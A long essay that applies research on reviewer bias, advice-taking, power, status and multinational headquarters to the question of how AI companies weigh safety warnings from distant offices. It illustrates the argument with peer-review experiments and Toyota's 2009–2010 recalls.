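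The scientists scored the abstracts from 4 to 20. Attributing an abstract to a famous American university or a foreign one, instead of a lesser American one, changed the average score by less than 0.3 points, even at the outer limits of a 99% confidence interval. Participants also said whether they would open the full paper and whether they would choose the abstract for a conference talk. Of the 36 comparisons across the three measures and six fields, two were statistically significant, about as many as chance would produce. Public health researchers were less inclined to open a paper from a foreign university, and political scientists were less likely to choose an abstract for a conference if it came from a famous American university.

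These results are evidence against a large general bias, but they don't rule out a small one. On the two yes-or-no questions, the data could not exclude odds ratios between 0.68 and 1.35, so an effect the size of the one in the 2015 trial is still possible. All the foreign universities were active enough in research to appear in an international ranking, so the contrast was probably milder than the one between Harvard and Mzuzu. Only about 7% of invited scientists took part, and those most prone to bias may have been less likely to join.

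Nielsen and colleagues also point out that they asked people to read an abstract carefully and then rate it. Their experiment therefore cannot detect bias in people who see an unfamiliar university and skip the abstract.

### When reviewers make real decisions

Survey participants lose nothing by misjudging an abstract. Conference and journal reviewers are more like release staff, because their verdicts affect someone.

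In an early experiment, from 1982, Peters and Ceci took a dozen published psychology papers, replaced their institutions with fictitious or unknown ones, and resubmitted them to the journals that had published them. The journals accepted only one. This is weak evidence that the institution mattered, because they did not resubmit any papers with their original institutions for comparison. Reviewers disagree a great deal about ordinary submissions, so some of the papers might have been rejected anyway.

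The American Heart Association received about 13,500 abstracts a year for its annual meeting in the early 2000s. Its reviewers could see authors' names and institutions in 2000 and 2001 but not from 2002 to 2004. Joseph Ross of Yale and colleagues compared the two periods in *Effect of blinded peer review on abstract acceptance* (2006). When reviewers could see this information, the association accepted 40.8% of American abstracts and 22.6% of the rest, so American abstracts were about 80% more likely to be accepted. Once it was hidden, that advantage fell to 41%, according to Science News' *Study finds bias in peer review*. Abstracts from prestigious American universities also lost some of their advantage.

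About half of the American advantage therefore disappeared when the association hid the names from reviewers. Since it did not assign abstracts to the two systems at random, other changes after 2001, such as a different mix of submissions, may explain some of the drop. Reviewers who couldn't see where an abstract came from still preferred the American ones, perhaps because the research was better, the English was more fluent or the topics suited an American meeting. Some reviewers may also have recognised the work.

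*Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) reports a randomised experiment run by the organisers of WSDM, a computer science conference on web search and data mining. The experiment covered 500 submissions and nearly 2,000 reviewers. Each paper had four reviewers, only two of whom could see the authors' names and affiliations. Those two were more likely to recommend papers from top universities, with an odds ratio of 1.58 (95% confidence interval 1.09 to 2.29). At that ratio, a paper with a 30% chance of a favourable review without names would have about a 40% chance if reviewers could see that it came from a top university.

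Country had no detectable effect. The odds ratio was 1.01 for papers from the United States and 1.15 for papers from the reviewer's own country, although both intervals were wide. Skopec and colleagues suggest that the university's name may itself have been a cue to the country, since 45 of the world's 50 top-ranked computer science departments are in rich countries. Reviewers may also have cared about the institution and not the country. If so, a well-known laboratory in London might easily get its findings considered in San Francisco, while an unknown contractor in Ohio could find it as hard as one in Nairobi.

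In the conference experiment, reviewers bid for the papers they wanted before the reviews began. Those who could see authors' names bid for 22% fewer papers and favoured papers from top institutions. Bias at this stage would be easy to miss in a company, because if nobody opens a safety report, there is no verdict to examine.

A randomised experiment at the *American Economic Review*, published in 1991, had a different result. According to Nielsen and colleagues, hiding the authors' identities did not change how papers from highly ranked universities fared against those from lower-ranked ones. Two studies, of one journal and one conference in different decades, are not enough to explain why the results differ.

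A University of Innsbruck group tested the effect of an author's fame rather than country or institution. In *Pandora's Box*, the group reports asking 3,300 researchers to review an economics paper by Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate with 54,000 citations, and his former doctoral student Sabiou Inoua, who had 42. Some invitations named only Smith, some only Inoua, and some neither. The reported acceptance rates were 38.5% when the invitation named Smith, 30.7% when it named neither, and 28.5% when it named Inoua. These rates evidently leave out people who never replied, since only 821 people, 25% of those invited, accepted.

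At the invitation stage, being famous helped more than being unknown hurt. The gap of about eight points between the laureate and no name is much larger than chance would normally produce, but the two-point gap between no name and Inoua is not. The group then randomly assigned one of the three versions to each reviewer who had seen no name in the invitation, and the version under the laureate's name received the highest marks. Most distant teams in AI companies have no equivalent of a Nobel laureate, but headquarters may have one. A famous researcher's clean result could then receive too much weight, even if nobody thinks less of Hyderabad's alarm.

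### From abstracts to safety findings

None of these experiments involved a safety finding, and the effects could be smaller or larger inside a company. The participants were judging strangers, but release staff usually know something about the Hyderabad team, including whether its last report was right, so the team's country should influence them less. Participants in the 2015 trial also spent less than two minutes on each abstract, whereas someone who will be held responsible for a bad launch may read more carefully.

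On the other hand, reviewers rarely lose anything by accepting an abstract. A safety finding is bad news, and accepting it may mean a delay that colleagues will resent. Reviewers could then use the fact that a report comes from an unfamiliar office as a convenient reason not to believe it. Nielsen and colleagues think effects might be larger where reviewers have more at stake, though they did not test this. All of these experiments also used written text, whereas people on a call hear the team's accents too.

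The size of the effects matters too. In the earlier Hyderabad example, a 12% chance of a serious flaw was just enough to justify a delay. If the team's unfamiliar name divided the odds of a flaw by 1.58, the ratio from the WSDM experiment, the estimated probability would fall to about 8% and the company would ship the model. This is a loose analogy, since recommending a paper is not the same as estimating the probability that it is right. But it suggests that a discount of this size would change the decision only when the loss from shipping the flaw would be about 8 to 12 times the loss from a delay. Even at the top of that range, with a 12% chance of a flaw, the average loss from shipping is only about 1.5 times the loss from delaying.

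Small effects could do more damage before a report reaches the release staff, because they can compound each time someone decides whether to forward it. Suppose a report must pass through three people, and each forwards 80% of reports from headquarters. About 51% of those reports arrive. If a distant office's name divides the odds of forwarding by 1.58 each time, each person forwards about 72% of its reports and only 37% arrive. With the ratio of 1.28 from the 2015 trial, 43% arrive. This could happen even if nobody in the chain thought the evidence was weak. Applying the same ratio at each step is an assumption, but forwarding a report is close to recommending an abstract to a colleague, and willingness to recommend was one of the two ratings that changed in the crossover trial.

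Some of the difference may also be justified. Walter Kukull, an epidemiologist at the University of Washington, told Reuters Health that readers of the crossover abstracts may have doubted whether a team in a poor country had the resources or expertise to do the work. He said this could be a matter of trust, "thus a purposeful judgment", and that reviewers of grant applications probably should consider who the investigators are and where they work.

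Kukull has a point about summaries. An abstract leaves out almost everything about how a study was done, so a reader with no other information may reasonably judge it by where it was done, provided that error rates differ between teams in different places. But his explanation doesn't fit the pattern of results very well. If the clinicians had doubted that Mzuzu could run a proper trial, their ratings for strength of evidence should have dropped the most, but those dropped the least. They may have taken the strength question to be about study design, and given a randomised trial a high mark whoever ran it.

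Kukull also thinks that full papers might have reduced the effect. A company can easily test this by giving its reviewers much more than an abstract, such as the 200 Hindi answers, the prompts and the model version. Reviewers who have all of this have little left to infer from the fact that the work came from Hyderabad. If the office still changes their verdict, missing information is unlikely to be the reason. The American Heart Association's reviewers favoured American abstracts even without names, so at least part of what they valued was visible in the text. A reviewer who gives credit for clear methods and then adds more for a well-regarded location is probably counting the same thing twice.

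Companies may also use language models to sort incoming safety reports, and experiments on clinicians and academics are a poor guide to whether a model will rank reports from San Francisco above those from Nairobi. A company can check by running its own version of the crossover trial, submitting each old report twice with only the office name changed and counting how often the priority changes. The company needs no cover story, and it doesn't have to wait a month between rounds if the model keeps no memory between runs. It should also submit some reports twice with the same office name, as the English trial did with the Oxford label, because a model's answers can vary from run to run.

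Even a slight preference for certain countries or institutions would matter, since one model might sort every report the company receives. A test that changes only the name at the top of a report won't catch everything, because a report from Nairobi may also mention Kenyan clinics or quote prices in shillings. The company would need to vary those details as well, without changing anything relevant to the risk.

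## Whom do groups treat as the expert when colleagues disagree?

Unlike the people who rated abstracts, headquarters staff usually have results of their own to defend. For example, staff in San Francisco may have already run their own tests and found nothing when a team in Hyderabad raises an alarm. Psychologists study a simple version of this situation by asking people a factual question, showing them someone else's answer, and letting them revise their own. Most people revise too little, even when the other answer comes from an anonymous stranger who is just as likely to be right. Headquarters staff could therefore give a distant team's finding too little weight even if none of them has a low opinion of the Hyderabad office.

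### How far people move towards advice

The usual measure is the *weight of advice*, which is how far a person moves from their first answer towards the adviser's, as a share of the whole distance:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, measures the weight people give to advice by how far they move toward it. In his example, a participant guesses that the Suez Canal opened in 1905, sees that an adviser guessed 1830, and settles on 1885. The participant has moved 20 of the 75 years between the two guesses, a weight of about 0.27. A weight of zero means ignoring the advice, one means adopting it, and a half means settling midway between the two guesses.

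The canal opened in 1869, so averaging the two guesses would have given an answer less than two years off, while 1885 is 16 years off. Averaging does especially well in this example because the two guesses miss in opposite directions. But errors cancel often enough that averaging is usually the most successful strategy, according to *Seeking advice*. The paper also says the most consistent finding in this area is that people give too little weight to other people's estimates.

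In Yaniv's first study, 30 students answered 15 questions of this kind, saw estimates drawn at random from other students' answers, and answered again. They earned a small bonus for accuracy. The average weight of advice was 0.27, and 28 of the 30 students averaged below 0.5. The advisers were, if anything, slightly more accurate, with an average error of about 50 years compared with the students' 56.

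The weight varied widely around the average. It was 0.3 or less on 58% of answers and 0.7 or more on 22%. If release staff behaved the same way, they might barely react to most reports from a distant team and accept a few almost entirely.

In earlier experiments, Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000, *Advice Taking in Decision Making*) found that people could tell good advice from poor advice but gave too little weight to both. Advisers also lost a good reputation more easily than they gained one. Three correct alarms from the Hyderabad team might therefore raise its standing less than one false alarm lowers it, which is another reason to count alarms instead of relying on memory.

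By 2006, when Bonaccio and Dalal reviewed the field in *Advice taking and decision-making*, it was well established that people give advice too little weight and that confident people take less of it. In *Behavioral and organizational research on advice-based decision making*, Kämmer describes a later review of 143 studies published between 2006 and 2020, in which she and her colleagues found two distinct bodies of work, one on behaviour and one on organisations. The precise figures here come from the behavioural work, mostly from students answering quiz questions, so they are a poor basis for predicting how much weight a particular company gives to advice.

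Yaniv's students got most of the benefit of the advice even though they underweighted it. Seeing it cut their average error from 56 years to 45. Yaniv calculated that adding 0.17 to the weight on every question, which would have brought the average weight up to the best level, would have cut the remaining error by only 3% to 6%, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. This is reassuring for a company that only wants a rough estimate of a risk, but less so for a release decision, where an estimate that is slightly too low can fall on the wrong side of the threshold.

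### Why people favour their own evidence

Yaniv's explanation is that people know the reasons behind their own answer but not those behind the adviser's. If so, people who know more should take less advice, because they can think of more reasons for their own view. As expected, the more accurate half of the students gave advice a weight of 0.20, compared with 0.33 for the less accurate half.

In a second study, with 48 people, Yaniv varied how far the advice was from each person's first answer. The more knowledgeable half gave a weight of 0.33 to advice close to their own answer and 0.17 to advice far from it, while the less knowledgeable half weighted advice about equally at every distance. This is partly reasonable, since an answer far from a well-informed person's own is more likely to be wrong. But a warning about a model that headquarters considers safe is always far from headquarters'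 view, and the staff who know the model best may be the least willing to change their minds.

Sending San Francisco the 200 Hindi transcripts may not solve the problem, because experiments suggest that people discount evidence they didn't gather themselves. In *Not Learning from Others*, by Conlon, Mani and colleagues (2026), two people separately gathered evidence on the same question and could discuss it before each made a private guess. The researchers picked one partner's guess at random and split the earnings from it equally, so neither had a reason to mislead the other. Even so, people's guesses responded 54% less to evidence their partner had found than to evidence they had found themselves.

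Conlon and colleagues report that the gap remained when the experimenter passed on the partner's information perfectly, and even when participants saw the partner's evidence themselves, so poor communication didn't explain it. This suggests that San Francisco staff should run some of Hyderabad's prompts themselves as well as read the results. A finding they reproduce would be at least partly their own, though these results don't show whether that would close the gap.

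People may also discount a colleague's finding partly because they have already formed a view. In an experiment that Yaniv (2012) describes, participants who saw other people's opinions before forming their own made more accurate estimates. They weighed the opinions without bias, while the rest stuck to their prior view, according to the summary in Cognition and Culture's *Decision-making for a social world*. Yaniv also notes that people with a view of their own give other opinions about the same total weight whether there are two, four or eight of them. If two more offices independently confirmed Hyderabad's alarm, they might therefore add very little to its influence, though by likelihood ratios they should add a great deal.

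Some of this may not be a mistake, because moving halfway toward the advice is the right benchmark only when adviser and judge are equally accurate. *Context of advice*, a thesis chapter, points out that when the adviser is an expert, even an equal split gives the advice too little weight. But a judge who is better informed than the adviser should move less than halfway.

*Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, a chapter of the same thesis, gives the other reason. It argues that people bring habits into the laboratory from everyday life, where trusting too readily can end very badly. This may well explain why participants in Conlon's experiments discounted partners who shared their earnings. It is a weaker excuse inside a company, where headquarters can inspect the evidence and rerun the test.

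A reviewer who underweights all other people's findings equally is not discounting by origin, but in practice results from a team on the next floor may feel like the reviewer's own. If release staff helped design San Francisco's fraud test or sat in the meeting about its results, they know the reasons behind it, whereas they learn of the Hyderabad test from a document.

### What power does to listening

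Headquarters also has the power to decide, and people with power seem to use advice less. *Power, competitiveness, and advice taking* (Tost, Gino and Larrick, 2012) reports four experiments on this. In the first, 107 students estimated the weights of people in photographs. Some then wrote a few sentences about a time they had power over someone, some about a time someone had power over them, and the rest about their last trip to the supermarket. They then saw another person's estimates, all within 5% of the truth, and could revise their own.

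The students who had written about having power ignored the advice completely on 66% of their judgments, compared with 34% for the supermarket group and 26% for the group that had recalled being powerless.

Two further experiments varied how good the adviser was. In one, students guessed the value of coins in a jar, and some advisers had practised ten times with feedback. High-power students ignored these experienced advisers on about 75% of judgments and novices on 68%, a difference that could be chance. Low-power students ignored the experienced advisers on only 9%. The pattern was similar in a third experiment, when participants learned that their adviser had been among the best 5% at the task. Tost and her colleagues think powerful people see an expert as a rival. In the third experiment, high-power participants reported feeling more competitive than low-power participants when the adviser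 was an expert, but not when the adviser was average.

The fourth experiment, with 202 adults recruited online, tested a remedy. All of them wrote about having power. Half expected to cooperate with their adviser on a later task, and half expected to compete. Those expecting to compete ignored expert advice on 39% of judgments, compared with 15% for those expecting to cooperate. If this carries over, release staff who share a target with the Hyderabad team may listen to it more than staff who meet the team only when it wants to stop them.

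In May 2025, Harvard revoked the tenure of Francesca Gino, a co-author of this paper, and ended her employment. A business school investigation had concluded that she committed academic misconduct, according to Lee, Mao and Paulus in *Harvard Revokes Tenure From Francesca Gino*. *After Losing Tenure, Francesca Gino Maintains Her Innocence* (Byrne, 2025) reports that she denies any misconduct. The article by Lee and colleagues does not mention the advice paper, but Many Co-Authors, a website that collects information about where the data in Gino's papers came from, lists all four experiments as hers. The site relies on co-authors' unvetted answers about whether she was involved in collecting the data, which could mean only that a survey ran on her account. None of this shows that anything is wrong with the four experiments, but it is a reason not to rely heavily on their exact numbers.

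A research team that did not include Gino published four studies in 2011 that also support the general finding. In one, a survey, working professionals rated their own power and their co-workers rated how well they took advice. The more powerful professionals took less advice, partly because they were more confident. In another, participants with more power were also less accurate. The survey cannot show that power caused the difference, since people who ignore advice may be more likely to gain power, but the pattern was the same in the experiments.

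Writing about power for a few minutes is not the same as having the authority to make a decision, and a release manager under scrutiny may not feel powerful. But the results do suggest a risk for teams outside headquarters. In the coin experiment, low-power students dropped their own answer and adopted the experienced adviser's on half of their judgments. A Hyderabad team that sees San Francisco's clean result might withdraw a correct warning, and headquarters would never learn of the disagreement.

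### How status stands in for expertise

Advisers in laboratory studies can come with a label such as "top 5%", but colleagues in a company often have to guess who knows most. They may go by who has a senior title, who built the product, or whose office the chief executive visits. These are signs of status, the standing others grant a person or group, and may not reflect expertise.

Organisations can differ in which characteristics they treat as signs of status. *The Organizational Selection of Status Characteristics* examined how programmers in an open-source software organisation ranked one another, and found that the organisation had developed its own shared beliefs about status. It argues that organisations filter the status signals people bring from the wider society, and sometimes transform them. An AI company therefore need not adopt the wider world's ranking of countries. It could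 give standing to people who have found serious flaws, wherever they work, or create a new hierarchy in which only those who trained the model are thought to understand it.

The study closest to the situation of a distant safety team is *Owning the Code* (Metiu, 2006). Metiu observed software developers building a new product in two groups, one on the West Coast of the United States and one in Bangalore. Earlier research on such teams had emphasised communication, task design and incentives to cooperate, but Metiu concentrated on status. One group had higher status, which influenced how its members saw the remote group and how willing they were to cooperate with it.

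The higher-status group used what Metiu calls *closure strategies*, informal ways of keeping the other group out of the collaboration. No rule had to exclude the lower-status developers, so the organisation chart would have shown a single team throughout. Distance made exclusion easier. Shutting out someone on another continent may take nothing more than a slow reply, without the awkwardness of shutting out a colleague at the next desk.

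The exclusion then widened the status gap that had helped cause it. Metiu describes status as both an input to and an output of relations between the groups. A group that stays outside the important work has fewer chances to show it can do that work, and its absence seems to confirm that it was never central. On this account, more video calls would not fix the problem by themselves, because the higher-status group has something to lose by letting the other in.

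In safety work, the worry is that excluding a team may eventually make a low opinion of it correct. Suppose San Francisco stops sending Hyderabad the current version of the model because Hyderabad's reports rarely change anything. The team now tests old versions, and its false alarm rate rises from 10% to 20%. The likelihood ratio of its alarm falls from eight to four, and the 12% chance of a serious flaw in the earlier example falls to less than 7%. Headquarters would now be right to ship, but only because it had stopped giving the team the current model.

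Metiu studied one team, so the research cannot show how common this is. Writing code also differs from testing a model, because a developer who cannot change the shared code can contribute very little, while a tester with access to the finished model can produce a finding without anyone's cooperation. Acting on that finding still depends on the people who own the model.

### Deference to expertise

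Researchers who study *high-reliability organisations*, which run dangerous operations with few serious accidents, describe a principle called *deference to expertise*. In a crisis, whoever knows most about the problem makes the decisions, whatever their rank, and authority returns to the usual chain of command afterwards. If a junior technician is the only person who understands a failing pump, the technician decides whether to shut it down.

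Deference goes further than taking advice, because the organisation adopts the expert's answer as its own. A judge who takes advice still decides how far to move towards it. In the terms of the experiments, an organisation that defers commits itself to giving the expert's answer a weight of one.

Whether deferring to the expert is wise depends on how much better the expert is. In Yaniv's first study, the advisers' average error was 50 years and the students' was 56, so adopting every piece of advice would have given the students an error of about 50. They moved only a quarter of the way toward the advice and reduced their error to 45, because their own estimates held useful information that complete deference would have discarded.

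As a rough statistical rule, averaging two people's answers is better than using only the better judge's answer unless the other person's typical error is more than about 1.7 times as large. This holds even if a company has correctly identified the better judge. The rule assumes that both people are right on average and that their errors are independent. If their typical errors are *a* and *b*, the average of their answers has a typical error of √(*a*² + *b*²)/2, which is larger than *b* when *a* is more than √3 times *b*. A person who reads no Hindi is surely far more than 1.7 times worse than a Hindi speaker at judging whether a Hindi phone script would fool anyone, so headquarters should defer on that question.

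The evidence for the principle comes from case studies, which can show how an organisation with a good safety record works. But an organisation with a poor record might defer to its experts just as readily, and a study of successes alone would not reveal that. The case studies also don't separate the effect of deference from that of the organisations' other practices, such as constant training, so a company that copied only deference might get little from it.

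The other difficulty is that somebody has to decide who the expert is. If headquarters decides during the dispute, it can sincerely defer to expertise and still get its own way, by concluding that the expert is someone in its San Francisco office. Status is likely to influence that choice, and the experiments on power suggest that the people choosing may be poor at recognising someone who knows more than they do. Where no track record settles the matter, a company can name the expert on each type of question before any results exist. For instance, it could agree in January that Hyderabad judges whether Hindi answers would be usable. Headquarters can still choose badly, but it doesn't yet know which choice would allow the launch.

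### When each site knows something different

The Hyderabad team knows the language and how local scammers work, while the San Francisco team knows the model and the filter that will sit in front of it. It is more useful to split the safety question by what each team knows than to ask which team is the expert on whether the model is safe. Asking for a single expert invites the higher-status team to claim the whole question.

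Suppose the company wants to know what share of the model's answers to the Hindi test prompts would both help a real scammer and get past the filter. The Hyderabad team judges that half of the answers would help. It has never seen the filter and guesses that the filter blocks half of them, so its estimate is 25%. The San Francisco team knows from its tests that the filter blocks 90% of harmful answers. It has only machine translations of the transcripts and guesses that one answer in ten would help a scammer, so its estimate is 1%.

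Each site is right about one of the two numbers. If the company takes each number from the site that knows it, the estimate is half of 10%, or 5%. Deferring entirely to San Francisco gives 1%, which is five times too low, and deferring entirely to Hyderabad gives 25%, which is five times too high. Averaging the two sites' estimates gives 13%, which is also wrong.

The split has to follow what people know, which may be narrower than their job titles suggest. If San Francisco measured the filter on English answers, its 90% figure applies only to English. If the filter blocks only 60% of harmful Hindi answers, the share that gets through rises to 20%, close to Hyderabad's original estimate. Neither site is an expert on how the filter handles Hindi until somebody tests it. San Francisco has the filter and Hyderabad has the answers, so they would have to run that test together.

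## How do headquarters treat warnings from foreign offices?

Someone in San Francisco has to answer Hyderabad's email before the two offices can test the filter together. Researchers who study multinational firms have long asked why headquarters responds to some foreign offices and overlooks others. Most of their work concerns sales, products and budgets, so it applies to safety only by analogy. Toyota's recalls of 2009 and 2010 are a closer comparison because they involved a real hazard, offices on three continents and decision-makers in Japan.

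### How a foreign office gets noticed

Senior executives cannot follow every subsidiary closely. In *Weight versus voice*, Birkinshaw and Bouquet (2008) used questionnaires and archival records on 283 subsidiaries to study what earns a foreign subsidiary their attention. They found that attention comes from the subsidiary's position within the company (*weight*) and its own efforts to be heard (*voice*). How much attention voice brings depends partly on the subsidiary's distance from headquarters and on how good it is at work close to the customer, such as marketing.

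*The attention game*, an article on how executives divide their attention, describes the traditional view that important subsidiaries are those that contribute a lot in sales, raw materials, manufacturing or technology. None of these contributions makes a safety finding more likely to be true. A company may sensibly listen first to the office with the largest market, because more people could be hurt there. But AI companies usually sell the same model in many countries, so a flaw that a small Nairobi office finds may also affect users in Texas.

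*Trapped in a vicious circle* (2017) argues that subsidiaries with little weight cannot gain influence by proposing initiatives, so they stay marginal and their next proposal fares no better. The argument is theoretical, and it may seem to contradict the results from the 283 subsidiaries. Both could be true, since speaking up could help the average subsidiary but not the least important ones. A safety team also has a less welcome message than the subsidiaries in this research, which were mostly offering headquarters a chance to grow.

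Subsidiaries sometimes try to avoid headquarters' attention because it can bring interference, as Ambos and Birkinshaw (2010) point out in *Headquarters' Attention and Its Effect on Subsidiary Performance*. In their sample, also of 283 subsidiaries, those that received attention performed better than their peers when they had a good deal of freedom or power of their own. The study measured business performance, not safety, but something similar could happen in testing. If headquarters in San Francisco responds to an alarm by taking the tests away from the Hyderabad team, the team may regret having raised it.

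Monteiro, Arvidsson and Birkinshaw (2008), in *Knowledge Flows Within Multinational Corporations*, studied subsidiaries that are cut off from the exchange of knowledge inside their firms. They investigated 171 marketing subsidiaries of six Swedish corporations, including Ericsson and Volvo, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Being in the “Out” Crowd*. Monteiro and colleagues describe knowledge transfer as a search that starts when a unit has a problem and seeks help from units it perceives as highly capable.

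Searching among teams that headquarters already thinks well of may be a reasonable way to find a better sales technique, but it is a poor way to learn about a danger. San Francisco's own fraud tests found nothing, so its staff see no problem and no reason to search. If they did search, they would ask the teams they already think well of. A company that wants to hear about flaws it doesn't suspect therefore needs a way for distant teams to report them without being asked, and someone at headquarters whose job is to read those reports.

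### Warnings that never leave the office

A channel for warnings is of little use if people are afraid to use it. In *Sensemaking, Sense-censoring and Strategic Inaction*, Whittle, Mueller and colleagues report on the 30 months two researchers spent inside the British subsidiary of an American clothing company they call FitCo. The company had started in Britain, and the subsidiary was its largest profit centre outside the United States, with a turnover of more than $300 million. But headquarters in the United States set the product lines, advertising, sales targets and budgets.

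One of the researchers had joined as an unpaid consultant to improve how the office dealt with large retailers. At his project team's first meeting, the marketing manager warned that headquarters was growing more powerful and hard to fight. The consultant replied with an encouraging story about another firm, whose British office had changed its headquarters' mind. He also reminded the team about FitCo's former marketing director, who had clashed with global management and then suddenly left. People in the office had already concluded from gossip that he was sacked for the clash.

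The researchers followed seven issues over the following months. The team decided to tell senior British managers the truth about the company's strategy, but cut the parts that seemed to blame headquarters. It thought the budget for launching a new sub-brand was too small to meet the sales target, but did not ask for more. When headquarters raised the targets again, the team kept its objections from the British board. Staff also previewed a television commercial made in the United States for British teenagers. It featured American celebrities whom most British people would not recognise. Staff thought it was laughable but saw no point in objecting, and it flopped when it aired.

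Whittle and colleagues call this *sense-censoring*, when people hold back their view of a situation because of the reaction they expect, whether or not anybody has tried to silence them. Headquarters may never have known that its British staff disliked the commercial, and could easily have taken their silence for agreement.

The team spoke up on some of the issues. It told the British board that merging three sub-brands into one would be a mistake, and later presented an alternative plan. The board seemed to agree both times but would not defy global policy. A product manager also repeatedly asked his American counterparts to let Britain design more of its own products, and they refused. So the team had some grounds for its pessimism. At FitCo, a team could keep an objection to itself, the British board could decline to act on it, or the Americans could reject it. The same could happen to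 a warning from a safety team that reports through a regional manager.

The researchers saw only the British side, so they cannot say how headquarters would have responded to the objections it never received. The consultant who retold the story of the marketing director was also collecting the data, and his retelling may have made the staff he was studying more cautious. Staying silent about a bad commercial is also easier than staying silent about a model that could injure a child, and a safety team can support its objection with transcripts. But a request to delay a launch is likely to annoy headquarters more than a complaint about an advertisement.

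An alarm deserves more weight when it comes from a team that reports only its strongest results, like the contractor afraid of losing its account, but silence from such a team is much less reassuring. With the Hyderabad test and the 5% prior from the earlier example, the chance of a flaw when headquarters hears nothing is about 1.2% if the team reports every alarm. If the team reports only half of its correct alarms and a fifth of its false ones, the chance is about 3.1%.

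Headquarters cannot tell from the warnings it receives how selectively a foreign team reports its findings. It could find out by asking for the result of every test, including those that found no problems, so that the team no longer has to decide what is worth mentioning.

### When the other site is missing the context

Silence can also have more innocent causes. Cramton (2001), in *The Mutual Knowledge Problem*, examined what happens when colleagues in different places lose track of what they know in common. People who share an office usually know without asking that a colleague is ill or that a deadline has moved, but people on different continents often don't, and may not realise they have missed something.

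Cramton studied 13 dispersed teams and identified five ways this shared knowledge breaks down. People fail to pass on facts about their own circumstances or to remember those of others. Information reaches only some members. Readers don't see which part of a message the writer thought was important. Some people get information sooner than others. People also aren't sure what silence means.

The Hyderabad team could run into all of these problems in one week. It puts the transcript of the phone scam on page four of a long report, but a reviewer in San Francisco reads only the first page. The team doesn't learn that the launch has been moved up, because nobody in Hyderabad is on the mailing list that announced it. After three days without a reply, the team concludes that headquarters has rejected its finding, when the reviewer has been on leave. Staff in San Francisco don't know the team is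 waiting, so they assume the matter can't be urgent.

Cramton uses attribution theory, which studies how people explain one another's behaviour. Each site can explain a failure by the other's situation or by the other's character. If staff in San Francisco don't know that their own access system locked Hyderabad out of the current model, they will probably blame carelessness when Hyderabad reports on an old version. They will then think less of the Hyderabad team, even if nobody was prejudiced against it at the start.

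*Navigating the mutual knowledge problem* (Koppman and Gupta, 2014) describes how people on distributed teams develop their own working practices to make up for missing common ground. It draws on ten months of interviews and records from two matched product development teams, one of which worked side by side. Developing such practices presumably takes time, and a contractor who tests one model for two weeks before a launch won't have much. A standard form at the top of each report, giving the model version, the filters in place and the launch date the team has been told, could provide some of the missing context.

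### Toyota's floor mats and pedals

In August 2009, a Lexus on loan from a dealer crashed in Santee, California, killing Mark Saylor, a highway patrol officer, and members of his family. A passenger had told the emergency operator that the accelerator was stuck. Investigators later found an unsecured floor mat of the wrong type on the driver's side. In 2009 and 2010, Toyota recalled more than 10 million vehicles for safety defects. The largest recalls were for floor mats that could trap the accelerator pedal and for pedals that were slow to spring back.

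Toyota then asked seven outsiders, chaired by a former US transport secretary, to review its handling of quality and safety. Their report was the Toyota North American Quality Advisory Panel's *A Road Forward* (2011). The panel visited plants in both countries and met Toyota's president and its critics. But Toyota had created the panel, which did not investigate any single crash or recall or try to assign blame, so its explanations are the judgment of well-informed outsiders rather than the findings of an inquiry.

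Toyota made its important decisions in Japan, including those about recalls in other countries. It had no chief executive for North America. Different American companies handled sales, engineering and manufacturing, and corporate affairs, and each reported separately to Japan. Toyota also preferred to decide by consensus after consulting everyone affected, which the panel thought had become impractical for a company selling cars in about 170 countries, especially in a crisis. The panel concluded that this structure had delayed information and slowed Toyota's response to safety problems.

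One of the Toyota panel's examples dates from 2000, when Toyota recalled a Lexus model in the United Kingdom because the driver's mat could rotate and interfere with the accelerator. The panel thinks that if Toyota had shared information better, the details would probably have reached North America, and engineers there would have looked harder at how pedals and mats fit together. In March 2007, American regulators opened an investigation into trapped pedals in another Lexus. Akio Toyoda, Toyota's president, admitted a similar failure with the slow pedals, saying that the company had not connected problems in Europe with problems in the United States.

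Another Toyota executive told Congress that most information had flowed one way, from the regions to Japan. Under that arrangement, the British and American offices can both report their problems to headquarters and still not know about each other's. Someone at headquarters has to notice that the reports are related.

Headquarters can be slow to recognise a fault that customers in different countries describe differently, as Toyota was with the 2007 Camry. Drivers in Japan complained that the engine was "knocking", a noise that occurs when fuel ignites too early. Toyota traced the complaint to the software of a sensor that detects knocking, and fixed it in about August 2006. After the car went on sale in the United States, drivers there complained of "hesitation" when they tried to accelerate. Toyota did not quickly recognise that this was the same fault, and American cars got the fix almost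 two years after Japanese ones.

An AI company could make the same mistake with a single flaw in a model. The Nairobi office might report it as bad medical advice, while the São Paulo office reports that the model forgets its instructions in long conversations. Suppose five offices each expect to see one such case a month by chance, and each sees two. An office that normally sees one case will see two or more in about 26% of months, so none of the five has much reason to worry. Together, though, they have seen ten cases when they expected five, and chance would produce ten or more only about 3% of the time. Headquarters is well placed to spot this, but only if it compares the transcripts, because the offices' labels would hide the pattern.

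### Distance, structure and defensiveness

The panel's account conflates several problems that have different remedies. The Camry delay is the clearest example of a problem caused by distance, because engineers in Japan and the United States heard about the same fault in different words and did not share what they knew. The British floor-mat recall is mainly a problem of structure. If Toyota's headquarters had been in Ohio and every region had still reported only to headquarters, the British notice could have got lost just as easily. A company with all its departments in one city could have the same trouble if they never talked to each other.

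In Toyota's factories, any worker who sees a fault can pull a cord to stop the assembly line. The Toyota panel found that the company was eager to hear criticism from inside but often defensive and skeptical about criticism from customers, regulators and rating agencies. It suggests that one of Toyota's principles, that the right process produces the right results, may be partly responsible. A company that is sure of its process may conclude that bad results are someone else's fault.

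People who study innovation call the reluctance to accept ideas from outside one's own group the *not-invented-here* attitude. An expert on Toyota's methods, quoted by the panel, described a similar attitude among middle managers at headquarters, some of whom had started to think that finding Toyota's problems was their job and that outsiders had no business doing it. The attitude is related to the finding of Conlon and colleagues that people respond less to evidence they did not gather themselves, but it adds pride. It also doesn't depend on nationality, since a complaint from a driver in Osaka came from outside Toyota as much as one from a driver in California.

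The 2007 investigation of the Lexus by NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, shows the consequences of this. Toyota teaches its staff to go and see problems for themselves, but the panel notes that in this case the regulator did so instead. NHTSA surveyed 1,986 owners, and 59 said that their car had accelerated unintentionally. Several had found the pedal caught in a groove in the rubber mat. NHTSA engineers then tested a car with a trapped throttle and found that stopping it took more than 150 pounds of force on the brake, compared with the usual 30. Toyota agreed to recall 55,000 mats but maintained that they had no safety defect.

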